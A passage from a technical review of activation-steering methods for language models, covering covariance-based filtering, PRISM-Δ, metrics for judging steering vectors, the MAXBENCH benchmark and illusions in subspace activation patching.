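Part of the lead comes from tuning. Xenos and colleagues chose k and r separately for each concept by cross-validation, whereas a plain difference of means requires choosing only a strength. On AxBench, the chosen values of r ranged from 0 to 300 and differed between models. For "specific names and entities", r was 10 in Llama, 0 in Qwen and 300 in Gemma. Fixing k = 32 and r = 1 for everything lowered the AxBench scores by 0.14 to 0.19, roughly half of the lead over the best competitor. The fixed version still beat every other steering method in 10 of the 12 settings, and both exceptions were on personality. Its scores better indicate what someone would get without a validation set for each concept.

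The lead also depends on how fluent the text must be and how well it must follow the instruction. With no minimum standard on AxBench, the method improved on the unsteered models by 404% on average, against 198% for the next-best method, Linear-AcT, which adjusts each number in the activation separately at several layers. When Xenos and colleagues required ratings of at least 1.5 out of 2 for both fluency and instruction-following, the figures were 184% and 138%, on the 32 concepts where every method could meet the standard. At a minimum of 1.6, only 11 concepts remained and the lead almost disappeared. For personality, Linear-AcT did better under the strictest standard, although its average left out a trait for which it didn't meet that standard in Gemma.

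An informal check fits the claim that the filtered vectors are cleaner. Xenos and colleagues passed each vector through the model's output layer to see which tokens it favours. For a concept about dates in programming in Qwen3 8B, the difference of means favoured "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests", while the filtered vector favoured "=datetime", "_utc" and ".strftime". This was one of two examples they chose to show. In the other, for the concept of surprise, the difference of means also had a sensible top token, "wow".

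### What centring and projection each contribute

The method makes two changes. It measures the target's displacement from the mean of all classes, and it projects that displacement. Xenos and colleagues tested these changes separately on AxBench. Projection raised the score of the ordinary difference of means by 0.28 to 0.36 and the score of the centred displacement by 0.17 to 0.19. Using both changes worked best in all three models.

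Judging by these figures, centring alone accounts for much of the gain. For Gemma, subtracting 0.17 to 0.19 from the full score of 0.84 leaves about 0.66 for the unprojected displacement, well above the best competing method's 0.53. This is probably because AxBench compares every concept with the same set of ordinary replies. If all the concept texts differ from those replies in some common way, such as which model wrote them, the difference of means includes all of that shared shift. With 50 concepts and one neutral class, the mean of all classes includes 50/51 of the shift, so centring removes nearly all of it before any projection.

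Only a few comparison concepts are needed. For 20 test concepts, Xenos and colleagues used the neutral replies plus 0 to 50 comparison concepts from a separate pool. Most of the improvement came with the first five to ten. The score was 0.811 with ten and 0.814 with 20, then fell with 50.

Simple algebra helps to explain why having no other concepts is a problem. The displacements of all the classes add up to zero, so if there are M comparison classes, their average displacement is −δ_t/M. Along the direction of δ_t, their mean scatter must therefore contain at least 1/M² of the target's squared displacement. After the subtraction, the displacement contributes to A with a weight of at most

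1 − r/M²

With ten comparison classes and r = 3, this factor is 0.97, so nearly all of the displacement survives. With one comparison class, it is exactly 1 − r. At r = 1 the displacement disappears from A, leaving only the difference between the two covariance matrices. At a larger r, the method penalises the direction it is supposed to keep. A researcher who has only honest and dishonest answers has one comparison class, and should collect data on other concepts or keep r well below 1.

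This makes the truthfulness results puzzling. That task has only truthful and untruthful sentences, so the method apparently had a single comparison class, and cross-validation chose r = 1 in five of six cases. The gains were still large. They must come from directions along which truthful sentences vary more than untruthful ones, not from removing what many concepts share.

### Human ratings and long conversations

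A language model, Qwen2.5 32B, judged most of these results, so Xenos and colleagues also had 23 people rate 296 of the AxBench texts without telling them which method had produced each one. The texts covered ten concepts and five conditions, including no steering. People and the model ranked the five conditions in the same order. The filtered vector averaged 1.01 with both the human raters and the model, and no other condition averaged above 0.66 with either. In comparisons on the same instruction, the filtered vector won 58% to 67% of the time, depending on the condition it was compared with.

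Human and model ratings agreed less on individual texts. Their rank correlation was 0.55 for the concept and for following the instruction, but only 0.19 for fluency, where people gave the top mark to 77% of texts and the model was stricter. A single person rated 202 of the 296 texts. The study therefore supports the ranking of the methods more than the exact scores.

The team also ran 20-turn conversations with Qwen3 8B, six for each of five AxBench concepts, and counted the replies that were fluent and on-concept. The table compares the average for the first three turns with the average for the last three.

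| Method | On-concept | Fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive covariance steering | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| Prompting | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 66% → 59% | 83% → 76% | 52% → 37% |
| Difference of means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |

Steering with the difference of means ended in repetitive loops. The prompted model gradually dropped the concept, while the model steered with the filtered vector kept it but wrote less fluently. The final gap between these two, 80% against 71%, could be chance, since each figure comes from about 90 replies. After the first turn, nobody scored whether replies answered the user, so a steered model that talked about islands regardless of the question would still have counted as a success.

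### Filtering with neutral text

A simpler filter uses ordinary text and doesn't require data on other concepts. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) applied it to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write stories for 171 emotions, averaged the activations for each emotion, and subtracted the mean across emotions. They then ran PCA on emotionally neutral transcripts, took the top components that together explained half of the variance, and removed them from every emotion vector. This smoothed out some fluctuation between tokens, but the main findings also held without it, and the researchers expect that some confounds remain.

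In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026), Khan, Ather and colleagues tested this filter on two small Qwen2.5 models. Filtering raised the AUC for telling one emotion from the others, averaged over layers and eight emotions, from 0.62 to 0.88 in the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.89 in the larger. It also improved steering. They built a vector for positive against negative emotions and measured how far it shifted the model's judgement of the sentiment of tweets. In the larger model, the filtered vector shifted it by 1.21. The unfiltered vector shifted it by 0.28, less than the best of 50 random directions (0.59).

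At the layers Khan and colleagues used, the filter removed only one direction, which held over 99% of the variance in neutral text. A vector that overlaps even slightly with such a direction gives an unreliable score. If 99 of 100 units of variance lie along the direction, a vector with a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to it picks up 0.99 units, about as much as all other directions contain together. This also explains why filtering did not help when they trained a classifier on all eight emotion scores to predict sentiment (90.7% accuracy before, 90.1% after). The classifier can combine the scores so that the part they share cancels. The large gains from filtering may therefore come more from removing one dominant direction in these models than from removing topic or style.

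*Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to filter the subject and difficulty of the maths problem out of steering vectors that compare different moments in a model's reasoning. The method runs the model on the questions alone, takes the top singular vectors of those activations, and projects them out of the steering vector. According to the paper, this weakens the wanted signal if it overlaps with the question directions. Removing one direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the concept leaves 95% of the concept vector's length, but removing one with a similarity of 0.8 leaves only 60%.

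### PRISM-Δ: the same idea inside attention

*PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) applies a related subtraction to attention. The aim is prompt highlighting, which means making a model rely more on a passage the user has marked. In each attention head, every token has a key, which affects how much other tokens attend to it, and a value, which is the content they receive from it. PRISM-Δ edits the keys of the marked tokens, and a variant also edits the values.

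To find the directions, Ge and colleagues run the model on a text alone, with a relevant question, and with an irrelevant question. If H, H⁺ and H⁻ hold the keys from these three conditions, one row for each of N examples, they compute

Ω = Hᵀ(H⁺ − H⁻)/N

The top left singular vectors of Ω define a projector P. If a direction u has the same relationship to the keys under both questions (uᵀHᵀH⁺ = uᵀHᵀH⁻), then uᵀΩ = 0 and P excludes u, however much the keys vary along it. Partly shared directions remain to the extent that the two conditions differ. The edit changes a key from k to k + gwPk, where g is the overall strength and w is larger for heads that respond more to the question's relevance. This amplifies the key's existing component in the subspace and, unlike contrastive covariance steering, adds no fixed vector.

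PRISM-Δ or its variant matched or beat the best earlier method in 19 of 20 combinations of model and task. It is less clear how much of this is due to the subtraction. Ge and colleagues swapped the two main components in and out on a task of naming a person's occupation from a biography. "Separate" means finding directions for each condition on its own.

| Directions | Weights on heads | Accuracy, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy, Qwen3 8B |
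|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Equal | 91.44% | 88.50% |
| From the difference | Equal | 91.42% | 88.22% |
| Separate | Graded | 91.52% | 88.90% |
| From the difference | Graded | 92.38% | 89.62% |

With equal weights, taking directions from the difference gave no benefit. With graded weights, it added 0.7 to 0.9 points, while the whole method gained about 12 or 13 points over the unedited model. The subtraction made the directions much less alike across heads, as expected if it removes shared structure, but this had little effect on accuracy. The best strength also varied widely. For one model and task it was negative, meaning that shrinking the supposedly relevant part of the keys worked better than enlarging it.

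### When the comparison data cannot help

These filters do not remove a confound that occurs only in the target class. Suppose the second axis in the worked example is now reply length. The target texts are unusually long, while the texts for all the other concepts are about the same length, so S̄ = diag(0.2, 0.2). Subtracting a multiple of this matrix lowers both variances equally and leaves the eigenvectors of A unchanged, so the cosine similarity with the length axis stays at 0.89 for every value of r.

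*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a real case in which models had to say whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradictory items, they almost always succeeded when they output "contradiction" and failed when they output "entailment". A vector built from successes and failures on these items therefore captures a preference for one label, whether or not it captures any reasoning. PCA on the same activations had the same problem. To filter out this preference, the comparison data must include the confound without the concept, for example items on which "contradiction" is the wrong answer. Texts about fishing or chemistry would not help, because they contain neither label. In the length example, adding long texts about other concepts would make S̄ large along the second axis, so the filter would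 work again. Repairing the original pairs achieves the same thing more directly.

The opposite failure occurs when the comparison concepts share the signal we want to keep, which could happen when filtering a direction for honesty against sincerity and frankness. Suppose S̄ = diag(8, 0.2), so that the other concepts vary mostly along the concept axis. At r = 1 the filter removes most of the concept and keeps the confound. The top eigenvector becomes (0.18, 0.98), and its cosine similarity with the confound rises from 0.89 to 0.98.

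The values of r that Xenos and colleagues selected for emotions may reflect this problem. Happiness, the only clearly positive emotion of the seven, received a heavy penalty in all three models, with r between 10 and 30. For contempt and disgust, which resemble each other and anger, r was never above 0.3, and for contempt it was zero in two models. Seven emotions are too few to establish a pattern, but we would expect these values if a strong penalty damages concepts that closely resemble others in the comparison set.

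Gorla, Sankararaman and colleagues (2023) describe the underlying limit in *Phenotypic subtyping via contrastive learning*, a paper on finding disease subtypes by comparing patients with healthy people. If the variation of interest lies entirely within directions that both groups share, comparing the groups cannot recover it without further labels. If the overlap is partial, the method becomes less sensitive. The paper also shows that a very large penalty causes trouble even without overlap. In the extreme case, the chosen direction must be orthogonal to every background example, including its noise, so each additional example removes a possible direction until none is left. For a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, 4,096 varied comparison texts would be enough to rule out every direction.

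Good comparison concepts resemble the target in topic, length, format and source but are unrelated to it in meaning. When a concept may be too close in meaning, as sincerity may be in a study of honesty, the researcher can build the vector with and without it and compare the two vectors on held-out prompts.

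## Measuring whether the subspace captures the concept

Researchers can check a direction or subspace in several ways before relying on it. The simplest checks reuse activations already recorded, and the most demanding require steering the model on new prompts and scoring its output. A subspace can score well on any of these checks while capturing something other than the intended concept, so it helps to know how each check can fail.

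### Agreement among the paired differences

Agreement is the average cosine similarity between the paired differences dᵢ and their mean m:

agreement = (1/n) Σ dᵢᵀm / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖m‖)

Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and each has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. The differences (3, 4) and (3, −4) have the same mean and so give the same steering vector, but each has a cosine similarity of only 0.60 with the mean.

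Agreement is best computed on pairs left out of extraction, because every difference used in extraction contributes to m. Even if n differences point in random directions, their agreement with their own mean is about 1/√n, which is 0.32 for ten pairs and 0.06 for 250.

Braun measured a closely related quantity, the length of the individual differences divided by the length of m. This ratio was around 2 for the most steerable of the 36 behaviours and averaged more than 4 for the least steerable. If all the differences have the same length, the ratio is 1 divided by the agreement. Lengths varied only moderately within each dataset, so these ratios correspond to agreements of roughly 0.5 and below 0.25. Since 0.5² = 0.25, about three quarters of a typical difference's squared length lies outside the steering direction even for the behaviours that steer best.

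A consistent confound raises agreement. In the earlier example, where honest replies were always longer, both paired differences were (2, 2, 0). Their agreement is a perfect 1.0, even though half of each difference's squared norm comes from reply length.

### Separation along the direction

Another check is how far apart the two sides lie along the direction. A researcher projects each activation onto the direction and computes the discriminability index

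d′ = |a₊ − a₋| / √(½(s₊² + s₋²))

where a₊ and a₋ are the average coordinates of the positive and negative activations, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 5 and 2 and the standard deviations are 1 and 2, then d′ = 3/√2.5 = 1.9. For normally distributed activations this corresponds to an AUC of 0.91.

Agreement depends on how the activations are paired and d′ does not, so the two can give very different results. Three pairs on very different topics might have coordinates of 1, 11 and 21 on the positive side and −1, 9 and 19 on the negative side. Every paired difference along this line is 2, so agreement is perfect, but d′ is only 0.24. The direction might still be useful for steering, but a monitor given one activation at a time could hardly classify it as positive or negative. d′ can also be high when agreement is low, because it ignores how widely the paired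 differences scatter in other dimensions.

Like agreement, d′ is inflated when measured on the data used to extract the subspace. Suppose the activations were noise, spread evenly over D dimensions, with n examples on each side. Along the difference between the two sample means, d′ would be about √(2D/n), or 4.0 for 500 examples a side in 4,096 dimensions. Real activations vary mostly along far fewer dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller, but measuring d′ on held-out pairs avoids it.

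This problem affects one of Braun's additional results. Braun also fitted LDA and logistic regression to 500 positive and 500 negative activations, then projected the same activations onto the resulting directions. The positive and negative projections hardly overlapped, even for behaviours where steering worked badly. However, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, so we can learn little about the behaviours from the lack of overlap.

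### The fraction of a vector that a subspace captures

For a subspace with several dimensions, a researcher can use the capture fraction, ‖Wᵀv‖² / ‖v‖², to measure how much of a known concept vector v lies inside it. Punglia and colleagues used the same fraction for differences between languages. If v = (3, 4, 0) and the subspace is the first axis, the capture fraction is 9/25 = 0.36. Adding the second axis raises it to 1. A random k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space captures k/d on average. For ten directions in 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.002, so almost any subspace found from real activations will look good by comparison.

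A subspace along which activations vary a lot can capture the concept vector and many unrelated vectors too. Suppose honesty is (2, 0, 0) and reply length is (0, 2, 0). The plane of the first two axes captures 100% of both. The conceptors that captured at least 95% of the sentiment vector also kept nearly every other direction that their training sentences spanned. A researcher should therefore also compute the capture fraction for unrelated vectors and the share of the variance in activations on ordinary text that falls within the subspace. Capturing 90% of the honesty vector is much stronger evidence that the subspace is specific to honesty if the subspace holds 2% of that variance than if it holds 80%.

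Capture also weights all directions equally, even if the model's output is more sensitive to some than to others. If a subspace captures 95% of a vector's squared length, the omitted part has √0.05 ≈ 0.22 of the vector's length. If the output were five times as sensitive to the omitted part as to the rest, the omitted part would have the larger effect (0.22 × 5 = 1.1, against 0.97 for the captured part).

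### Performance on new prompts

The most direct check is to steer the model on prompts that weren't used to find the subspace. For questions with two possible answers, researchers often measure the effect by the logit difference, which is the target answer's logit minus the other answer's. A logit is the score the model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities. Increasing the logit difference by 2 multiplies the odds of the target answer over the other by e², or about 7.4.

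The average change can hide many failures. If steering changes the logit difference on five questions by +3, +2, +2, −1 and −1, the average is +1, even though the difference moved the wrong way on 40% of the questions. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would move it the wrong way on about half of them, so the baseline for this failure rate is 50%.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, applied this test to the same 36 behaviours, which concern the model's personality, political and ethical views, and potentially dangerous tendencies. They steered Llama 2-7B-Chat and tested each vector on 500 new questions, repeating this for seven prompt types, the combinations of appended answers, instructions and worked examples mentioned earlier.

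All seven types moved the average in the intended direction, and none was clearly best. But 29% to 43% of the test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the type. This share varied much more between behaviours, from 3% to 50%. For the six most steerable behaviours, the average change was between 2.12 and 3.15, and 9.5% to 22.5% of the questions moved the wrong way. For the six least steerable, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, so those vectors were no more consistent than an unrelated vector would be.

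Vectors for the same behaviour from different prompt types often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, a behaviour that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others. For many pairs of prompt types, the correlation of steering success across behaviours was above 0.8. Across individual questions, the correlations were much weaker and sometimes negative.

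Braun concludes that unreliable steering comes mainly from how the model represents a behaviour, and that better training prompts can't fix it. The evidence fits that explanation, but all seven prompt types used the same questions and answer labels, so ambiguous questions or wrong labels would also cause poor steering with every prompt type. Rewriting the questions for some of the least steerable behaviours would help distinguish these explanations.

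### Whether agreement and separation predict steering

When Braun used pairs that differed only in the appended answer, both agreement and d′ correlated significantly with the size of the steering effect and with the fraction of questions that shifted in the intended direction. Agreement is less useful for choosing between prompt types. Adding instructions raised agreement so much that, with no appended answer, vectors from ten pairs were nearly identical to those from 500, but these vectors steered no better. This is probably because the same two opposing instructions add much the same difference to every pair, whether or not that difference is useful for steering.

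Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a preference between two answer tokens is a narrow measure of behaviour. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested newer models: two each from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets, of which 26 were about personality, five about truthfulness and seven about safety. Alongside agreement, they computed a signal-to-noise ratio

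SNR = ‖m‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)

where tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the total variances of the positive and negative activations. Unlike d′, this counts variation in every direction. They defined steerability as the slope of the average logit difference as the steering multiplier increases.

| Measure | Correlation with steerability, range over six models | Same, with dataset effects removed | Same, with layer effects removed |
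|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Dimensions occupied by the differences | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The correlations for the first two measures are strong, but vector length may explain part of them. Bhattarai and Alhanai multiplied every vector by the same set of factors, so longer vectors changed the activations more at every setting. SNR has the vector's squared length in its numerator, and low agreement shortens the vector because the differences partly cancel. We would expect some correlation even if all the directions were equally good. Scaling every vector to the same length before steering would remove this effect. Vector length is a weaker explanation for Braun's result on the fraction of questions that moved the wrong way, since lengthening a vector doesn't usually change the sign of its effect.

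Bhattarai and Alhanai also tested both measures on artificial activations in which they knew the true concept direction. SNR had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched this direction, and agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90. The two sides differed only in the concept and random noise, so the experiment shows that the measures detect noise in the estimate but does not test whether they detect confounds.

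Bas and Novak (2025) reached a different conclusion for free text in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, writing styles and impersonations of famous people, and had GPT-4.1 score the replies. The correlation between separation and a behaviour's average score was −0.045, which is indistinguishable from zero.

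This conflicts with the other studies less than it seems to. Bas and Novak describe their separation measure as a difference in activations in one place and a difference in behaviour scores in another, and neither version divides by the spread as d′ does. They also correlated it with the final score instead of the change from the unsteered model, so a behaviour the model already showed could score well without much help from the vector. Scores also peaked at moderate steering strengths and then fell, so a long vector could overshoot the best strength. Nobody has yet tested agreement and d′ on free text across many behaviours, with vectors of equal length and a tuned strength. Until someone does, a low value is a good reason to distrust a vector, but a vector with a high value still needs to be tested on the kind of text where it will be used.

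### Why a well-separated direction may not steer

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain how a direction can separate two classes and still have little effect on the output. They measure a concept by the total probability, q, that the model gives to words that express it. For a small steering vector, they show that the change in q is approximately the product of three factors:

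- Capacity is how much the model's output scores change at all when the activation moves along the vector.
- Responsiveness is √(q(1 − q)), which measures how much room the current text leaves for the concept. It is 0.5 when q is one half, 0.1 when q is 1% and 0.01 when q is 0.01%.
- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in the scores and the set of concept words. If it is negative, the vector suppresses the concept.

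They estimated these factors for 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. The output was sensitive to effectively only about 23 to 47 of several thousand directions, and these directions changed with the text. The vector that best promoted a concept also varied between texts, which may explain why so many of Braun's test questions moved the wrong way.

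Differences of means had 90% more capacity than random directions, but linear probes had only 38% more. This fits the AxBench result in which probes detected concepts as well as the difference of means did but steered less than half as well. When Shafran and Geva restricted their probes to directions with high capacity, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by only 3%. Many directions therefore detect a concept almost equally well, and ordinary probe training does not favor the ones that affect the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) likewise describes cases in which a concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output, and steering had no effect.

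### Sampling points from a subspace

The checks so far work best for concepts that are either present or absent. For a concept with many members, such as animals, the subspace must also be complete, as described earlier, and exclusive, meaning that it leaves out unrelated things such as vehicles. MAXBENCH (Appapogu and colleagues, September 2026) tests both properties by drawing random points from a subspace, steering the model towards them, and examining what it writes.

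The benchmark covers animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days of the week and years. For each member of a concept, such as "lion", GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences ending in that word, and the researchers recorded the activation just before it. They fitted each method ten times, leaving out some members or whole categories, to see whether the subspace extended beyond its training examples.

To test a subspace, they draw a random point s from it and mix it into the current activation:

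h′ = (1 − α)h + αs

The strength α is tuned on separate prompts and shrinks as the reply continues, so the model can return to the question. Each fitted subspace yields 150 replies, from 30 points for each of five test prompts. A language model scores each reply from 0 to 2 for the concept, fluency and following the instruction, as in AxBench. The concept score measures exclusivity.

A diversity score, also between 0 and 2, measures completeness. It is the sum of two entropies, one over individual members and one over categories, each divided by its maximum. Animals have seven categories, including "other". The category part is ln 2 / ln 7 = 0.36 if half of the animals mentioned are mammals and half are birds, and ln 6 / ln 7 = 0.92 if they are spread evenly over six categories. The MAXBENCH score is the harmonic mean of all four scores.

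These are some of the MAXBENCH scores, averaged over the six concepts, with the four models in order of size:

| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen 3.5 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single difference of means | 1.04 | 0.74 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
| Affine subspace from class means | 1.59 | 1.26 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.39 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Prompting | 0.98 | 1.61 | 1.71 | 1.75 |

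The affine subspace did better than the single direction in every model, although in Llama the gap was small compared with the variation between concepts and splits. Most of the improvement came from outputs mentioning the concept more often. Averaged over the four models, the concept score doubled from 0.61 to 1.23, while diversity rose only from 1.38 to 1.48. The benchmark is therefore stronger evidence that affine subspaces produce the concept reliably than that they cover more of it.

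Prompting beat every other method on average in the three larger models. The prompt told the model to make the concept the central subject of its answer and gave three examples. Gemma 3 1B often failed to do this, and prompting got a concept score of only 0.67 out of 2, compared with 1.64 for the affine subspace. In Gemma 3 27B, prompting scored 1.99. Steering may therefore look most useful in models that are too weak to follow the equivalent instruction.

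The results give little evidence of how many dimensions these concepts have, because the affine methods' scores barely changed with rank. As a control, the team fitted subspaces to a list of unrelated nouns, such as "king", "bread" and "window", which should need more dimensions and score worse than a real concept. This was broadly true in Gemma 3 1B and Llama, but in Gemma 3 27B, and for some methods in Qwen, certain real concepts scored below the unrelated nouns. Either the methods missed the structure of those concepts or the concepts have a shape that no flat subspace fits.

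### Whether replacement favours methods with an offset

Appapogu and colleagues attribute much of the affine methods' advantage to the offset b, the mean activation for the concept. The way they steer is likely to exaggerate this advantage. Let μ₀ be the mean activation for ordinary text and m the difference between the concept's mean and μ₀, so that b = μ₀ + m. A point from an affine subspace is s = b + Wz, where z is a list of random coordinates centred on zero. Mixing it into the activation gives

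h′ = (1 − α)h + αμ₀ + αm + αWz

Every sample therefore includes αm, which is a difference of means pointing towards the concept. The random part only adds variety.

For a single direction w, the sampled point is s = zw, with no offset. The random number z is negative half of the time, so half of the samples push the activation away from the concept. Ordinary steering always adds the vector with the sign that promotes the concept, so the benchmark puts the single difference of means at a disadvantage it wouldn't have in normal use.

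Replacement without an offset also disturbs the rest of the activation. Let h = (3, 1, 2), w = (0.6, 0.8, 0), α = 0.5 and z = 2, and suppose the concept's mean is b = (2, 1, 5). The sample from the single direction is (1.2, 1.6, 0), which gives h′ = (2.1, 1.3, 1). The third coordinate moves from 2 towards 0, although w is zero in that coordinate and the concept's mean there is 5. With the offset, the sample is (3.2, 2.6, 5) and h′ = (3.1, 1.8, 3.5), so the third coordinate moves towards its mean.

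The team tried ordinary addition but found that the replies kept mentioning the same few members of the concept. That justifies leaving it out of a test of completeness, but not out of a measurement of how reliably a direction produces the concept at all, which is where the affine methods gained most. The stable scores across ranks also support including addition in that measurement, since an affine subspace of rank one is just a single direction with an offset.

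The baseline of random points around b helps show what the offset does by itself. In Gemma 3 1B it beat the single directions and came fairly close to the affine subspaces, so the offset accounted for most of the effect there. The baseline did much worse in the other models. Fluency dropped to 0.64 out of 2 in Llama and 0.27 in Qwen, which suggests that noise in arbitrary directions damaged the text. Steering towards b with no random part would give a cleaner measure of how much the recovered directions add.

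A fairer comparison would sample only positive values of z for single directions. It could also replace only the part of the activation inside the subspace, using h′ = h − αPh + αPs, which leaves the other coordinates unchanged. As it stands, MAXBENCH shows that sampling should be centred on the concept's mean when using replacement, but it doesn't show whether a subspace is better than a single direction used for steering in the normal way.

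### Curved concepts

The best-known evidence that some concepts have a curved shape is the circle of weekdays in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*. The paper also reports that replacing an activation's angle on the circle with another day's changed the model's predictions about days accordingly. A flat subspace that contains the circle also contains its centre, which corresponds to no particular day. If Monday were at (1, 0) and another day near (−1, 0), the point halfway between them would be close to the centre at (0, 0). Sampling along the curve avoids such points.

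MAXBENCH includes a method that does this. It computes the mean activation for each day, uses PCA to reduce the means to a few dimensions, and fits a smooth closed curve called a spline through them. The method needs values with a natural order, so it can't be applied directly to animals or countries. These are its MAXBENCH scores for days of the week:

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
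|---|---|---|---|
| Curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
| Best affine subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Prompting | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |

The curve was the best method in Gemma 3 27B, about level with the best affine subspace in Qwen, and worse in Llama. When fitted to all seven days, it had an advantage because the affine methods saw only some of them. With days left out, it never clearly beat the best affine subspace. So even when a concept has a curved shape, a curved method may not be better for steering, at least if the aim is only to make the model mention different days. The curve might matter more for tasks that depend on the order of the days, such as working out which day comes three days after Friday.

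## Testing whether the subspace causes the behaviour

A subspace can separate the two sides of the contrastive pairs and steer the model on new prompts without playing any part in how the model normally produces the behaviour. An intervention creates activations that the model may never compute on its own, and later layers still respond to them, so it can produce the expected output through a mechanism that ordinary text never triggers. This may not matter to someone who only wants to change the output. But a monitor is useful only if the activations' component in the subspace rises and falls with the behaviour in unaltered runs, and a claim about how the model works needs evidence about the mechanism as well as the output.

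### Patching within a subspace

Activation patching tests such claims by copying an activation from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on a source prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activation at one layer and token. The researcher then runs the model on a base prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and replaces the corresponding activation with the stored one. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation was enough to change the answer.

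Subspace patching copies only the part of the activation that lies in the subspace:

h_patched = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The method takes the new coordinates in the subspace from the source run, so there is no strength to choose, as there is in steering. The component orthogonal to the subspace keeps its value from the base run. Using an offset in the projection makes no difference, because it cancels when the base run's projection is subtracted from the source run's.

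*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can mislead, using a network with three hidden units. An input x produces the hidden state (x, 0, x). The output is the sum of the three units weighted by (0, 2, 1), so it equals x. The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second unit is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third unit carries the input to the output.

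If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Their coordinates along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 are 0.71 and 3.54. Patching multiplies the difference, 2.83, by the direction and adds the result, (2, 2, 0), to the base state. The patched state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but the third unit still has its base value of 1. The output changed because of the second unit, which is 0 on every real input.

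| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 0, 0) | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Makelov and colleagues call a direction causally disconnected if no value along it changes the output, like the first unit. They call it dormant if the values it takes on real inputs don't change the output but other values would, like the second. Patching either unit alone doesn't change the output. Patching along their sum can, because the two inputs differ in the first unit and the patch writes part of that difference into the second.

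*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) calls a route a "hidden pathway" if it is inactive on natural activations but influences behaviour under an intervention. It also points out that an unnatural activation can be harmless. Patching the third unit gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but the mismatch is in a unit that does not affect the output.

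### The same effect in language models

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write information about which name came first to the residual stream, and that heads in later layers use it to copy the right name. The feedforward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads and seemed to contribute almost nothing.

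The team used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction carrying the order of the names. DAS trains a direction by gradient descent so that patching along it produces the desired output. They searched the hidden units of that feedforward part and the residual stream just after it. The feedforward part has 3,072 hidden units but only 768 output numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space, called the null space, have no effect on the output. The team split each trained direction into a null part and a remainder, and patched along each separately.

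The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the logit difference. At 100% the preference has disappeared, and above that it has reversed.

| What the patch copies | Feedforward part, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its null part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
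| Null part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the feedforward part, the trained direction had a large effect, although copying the entire activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. Removing the null part, which cannot influence anything by itself, also eliminated most of the effect. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every direction in the residual stream can affect at least one later layer, so the team defined the null part there as the part that has no effect on the three main name-copying heads.

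Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the feedforward part's weights with random numbers, and its effect was even stronger. The existence of such directions therefore doesn't depend on anything the model learned in that part. The researchers argue that nearly every feedforward part between two communicating components will contain such a direction, and that it would be surprising if all of them were involved in the task.

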